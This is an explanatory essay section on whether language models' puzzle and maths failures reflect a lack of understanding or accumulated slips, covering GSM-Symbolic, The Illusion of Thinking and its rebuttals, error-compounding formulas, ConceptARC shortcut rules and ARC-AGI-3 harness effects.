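In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used several of these changes in "GSM-Symbolic". They turned 100 of GSM8K's school maths problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. The new versions needed the same steps as the originals, but models' scores varied from one batch to the next and were usually lower than on the originals. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names, and adding clauses lowered them even more.

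Adding irrelevant facts caused the largest drops in accuracy, of up to 65%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, though five of Sunday's are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

Developers replaced those models long ago, so the scores are out of date. The method is still useful because a fixed set of published problems can't show whether a model could solve different ones.

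### The "Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known experiment on longer problems also came from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that can grow without any change to their rules:

- In the *Tower of Hanoi*, a stack of disks has to move from one peg to another, with a third peg to help. Only one disk moves at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one.
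- In *Checker Jumping*, red and blue checkers on a line swap sides by sliding forward into the one empty space or jumping over a checker of the other colour.
- In *River Crossing*, actors and their agents cross in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In *Blocks World*, stacks of blocks have to reach a new arrangement, and only the top block of a stack can move.

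The researchers gave each model 25 attempts at every size and checked each move with a simulator. On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this fall began at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the reasoning models started to write shorter chains of thought, though they had plenty of tokens left.

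Two further results seemed especially damaging. When the prompt included an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size as without it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also solved the five-disk tower (31 moves) almost every time but couldn't solve River Crossing with three pairs (11 moves), where it could go wrong as early as the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the training data may have included few of them.

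Sceptics welcomed the results. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, took them as evidence that even the newest reasoning models couldn't reason reliably beyond the kinds of problem in their training data.

### Objections and replications

Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Claude Opus, argued that the experiments were at fault. Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs can't cross in a boat for three, but the models scored zero for failing to solve them. Lawsen was right about this, and the revised Apple paper stops at five pairs. In response, it adds that most models had already failed at three pairs.

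Lawsen also blamed limits on answer length. He at first assumed that the solutions needed far more tokens than they do, but later corrected this. At his estimate of ten tokens a move, eight disks take about 2,550 tokens and twelve take about 41,000, which is within the models' limit of 64,000. He then argued that models were choosing to stop early, and quoted one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early could explain incomplete lists of moves, but not illegal moves. With ten disks, according to Shojaee and colleagues, the first wrong move typically came within the first 100 or so moves.

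His other suggestion was to ask for a program that prints the moves. Several models wrote a correct one for 15 disks in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for firm figures. The Apple researchers compare this to a student who lets software do the integrals in a maths exam. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the model has to write the software, but it could recall the program for this puzzle, which appears in many textbooks.

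Reversing or adding a rule would make this a better test. Suppose disks may move only between neighbouring pegs. Moving three disks from the left peg to the right one then takes 26 moves instead of 7, and the textbook program breaks the rule on its first move. A model that understood the puzzle should be able to write a new program, which a tester could check on a few disks.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid any limit on output length, they asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, starting each new request from the position the model had reached. The model still had trouble at about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, and often made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

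The results for River Crossing were very different. Gemini solved it with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes nearly 200 crossings. This is easier than it sounds because two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and they can repeat this until everyone is across. Gemini had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three because few sequences of crossings are safe, even though the solutions are far shorter. A longer solution therefore doesn't always make a problem harder, and a tester who only counts moves can misjudge how difficult a problem is for a model.

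### How small errors add up

To move n disks, you move the top n − 1 out of the way, move the largest, then move the n − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten disks.

If a solver gets each move right with probability p and never corrects an error, it finishes with probability

p^(2ⁿ − 1)

LeCun's argument about accumulating errors uses this formula, which fits this case better than most because one illegal move spoils the whole solution. The solver finishes ten disks only 36% of the time at 99.9% accuracy per move, but 90% of the time at 99.99%.

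| Disks | Moves | 99% right per move | 99.9% right per move | 99.99% right per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically zero | 2% | 66% |

The first of these solvers seems to collapse between five and eight disks, though it is just as accurate on each move. A sudden fall in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a model has stopped reasoning or never understood the puzzle. A person who understands the puzzle perfectly might also make a mistake somewhere in a thousand moves. But she would probably check her work, and catching nine out of ten mistakes would raise a solver's accuracy per move from 99.9% to 99.99%.

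The same arithmetic makes the failures on River Crossing look worse. A solver that gets each move right 99% of the time should get through 11 moves about 90% of the time. Occasional slips can't explain why a model nearly always fails such a short puzzle, so these failures are better evidence of a lack of understanding than those on the Tower of Hanoi. They are evidence about particular models, though, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs.

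Shojaee and colleagues doubt that random slips explain the collapse. They report that Claude made its first error before move 50 with twelve disks but after move 100 with ten, although a solver following one method should do equally well at first on both puzzles. A few early errors would be weak evidence against random slips, because a solver that gets 1% of moves wrong has about a 40% chance of making an error in the first 50. A consistent difference would be harder to explain that way. The researchers also made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token, and it still collapsed. This rules out unlucky sampling as the cause, but a wrong token can still be the most probable one.

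### Slips or lack of understanding?

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested whether models fail on long tasks even when they have nothing to work out. They gave the models a simple rule for finding which disk to move in the ten-disk puzzle: write the move number in binary and count from the right to the first 1. Move 4 is 100 in binary, where the first 1 from the right is in third place, so the third-smallest disk moves. The researchers labelled the disks in random order so that a memorised list of moves would be useless.

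Accuracy still fell as the number of requested moves grew. Apple's researchers had taken a similar result as a sign that models can't follow logical steps. Raju and Netrapalli argue instead that a model with a complete recipe doesn't need to reason, so its failures must come from accumulated noise. They think attention gives slightly too much weight to irrelevant tokens, and that these errors build up over a long text until the model produces a wrong token.

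They found that the formula for independent errors fitted their data badly. Theirs has two adjustable numbers, one for the noise and one for how many kinds of wrong token are plausible. When the latter is 2, it simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where c is the length of the task and r measures the noise. With r = 0.0001, it gives the figures below. The column for independent errors uses an error rate that gives the same accuracy at length 100.

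| Length | Independent errors | Raju and Netrapalli's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |
| 400 | 16% | 6% |

Accuracy stays high for longer and then falls faster, so noise can produce a drop that looks even more like a collapse. The formula fitted most results on eight tasks, including list reversal and multiplication. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When the researchers made the model follow one method, the formula worked again.

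A good fit doesn't prove that noise in attention is the cause, since other processes might give a similar curve. One of the two researchers works at Google DeepMind, which developed two of the three models. Other evidence also suggests that errors aren't independent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that when models were given the whole plan for a long task, their accuracy per step fell as the task went on. They were also more likely to make mistakes when the text already contained mistakes they had made. Letting them think first reduced this effect.

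Whether a model that follows a recipe badly understands it depends on what else it can do. A tester can find out more with short tasks, where slips should be rare:

- Set up random legal positions, including ones that the usual solution never reaches, and ask which moves are allowed.
- Show a list of moves that contains one illegal move, and ask where it is.
- Ask for both the next move and the position it leads to. *LEAD* (2026) uses this format to separate models' errors in choosing a move from errors in keeping track of the disks.
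- Change a rule and use few disks. With moves only between neighbouring pegs, a 99.9% solver should complete the 26 moves for three disks about 97% of the time. If the model often fails, slips aren't the reason.

If a model does well on all of these and fails only on long lists, it probably understands the puzzle but carries out the solution unreliably. That is a serious fault in a system that must do long tasks alone. Tal Linzen of New York University, whose lab got results similar to Apple's, told Quanta Magazine that people want a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls it reasoning.

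### Do newer models still fail?

Bubeck claimed that the Apple results came from a training quirk that models since GPT-5.5 don't have. He gave no figures for this, though he said it would be interesting to revisit the experiments. No one seems to have tested the claim independently yet.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles. Performance fell sharply, but at different levels of difficulty for different models. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5 Pro solved all six levels of a logic puzzle that most of the other models failed from the third level on. All the models failed the hardest water-jug puzzle, which requires measuring out an exact amount with two jugs.

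These models are all older than GPT-5.5, so the results can't refute Bubeck. They also show less than the researchers think. Utsho and colleagues expect a system that really reasons to get worse gradually, and they treat a sudden fall as a sign of pattern matching. But they also give the formula for repeated independent errors and note that it produces a sharp collapse, so a sudden fall can't distinguish reasoning from pattern matching. Their "collapse" category also includes answers that their program couldn't read.

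Subbarao Kambhampati offers another interpretation. He told Quanta Magazine that the Apple experiments had exposed an "inference horizon", a limit on the steps a model has learned to follow, and that newer models have extended this limit without necessarily learning the algorithm. A newer model that solves ten disks would support Bubeck's claim about that size but wouldn't settle the disagreement with Kambhampati. Settling it would require testing whether the model now fails on larger puzzles instead, and whether it still succeeds when a rule changes.

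### Right answers from the wrong rule

Changing a rule matters because a model can get a whole set of problems right with a rule that only happens to work there. Melanie Mitchell and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute looked for this in "Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?" (2025), using ConceptARC, a collection of visual puzzles built around simple ideas such as *inside* and *above*. Each puzzle has a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid.

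The researchers asked for the rule in words as well as the finished grid. They judged whether each stated rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong. When the grids were presented as text, the best models produced about as many correct grids as people did. But the models stated the intended rule much less often than people, and often relied on what the researchers call surface-level shortcuts.

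A puzzle's intended rule might be "keep the largest shape". If the largest shape is red in every example, the shortcut "keep the red shape" gives the same answers. The two rules give different answers on a new grid with a large blue square and a small red one.

With images instead of text, the models got far fewer grids right, but they still often stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it. Counting right answers therefore overstated the models' ability on text and understated it on images. Comparing answers with stated rules corrects both errors, as long as the stated rules are accurate. The work on faithfulness suggests they may not be, but a grid like the one with the blue square tests the rule without relying on the model's description of it.

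### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, uses unfamiliar problems rather than changed versions of familiar ones. Its problems are small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to find out by experiment what each action does and what the goal is. People can solve all of them. A system's score depends on how many games it solves and how many actions it needs compared with people.

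When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best AI model scored about half a percent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another on the same day, according to the foundation's "OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3". After these results, it is hard to claim flatly that language models can't handle unfamiliar problems. But both September scores are for the same model, so the gap between them must come from something other than the model.

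The difference was the *harness*, the software that shows the model the state of the game, carries out its moves and controls how much of the earlier play stays in view. The Standard harness treats models from every company alike, so the foundation uses it for comparisons. The other, the Provider Adapter harness, uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. No harness can play the games by itself, so The Next Web went too far when its headline said that an "AGI number" came from a harness, not the model.

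But the harness partly determines what the model's current state contains. A player who forgets what a lever did ten moves ago will struggle however well she reasons, and notes would help her as paper helps Craik's people with long calculations. Giving a model good notes is legitimate, but 99.9% is then a score for Astra together with its notes, and 62.7% is a score for Astra with a more basic arrangement, so neither is a score for the network alone.

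How much credit the model deserves for the higher score depends on what the extra software contributes. If it only stores and organises the model's findings, it is reasonable to count it as part of the system that understands the game. If it contained hints for this kind of game, some of the understanding would belong to the engineers. A tester could investigate by giving other models an equally good memory, trying Astra and the same software on quite different tasks, and reversing one rule of a game the system has just solved before having it play again. A system that had worked out the rules should detect that an action now has a different effect and change its plan.
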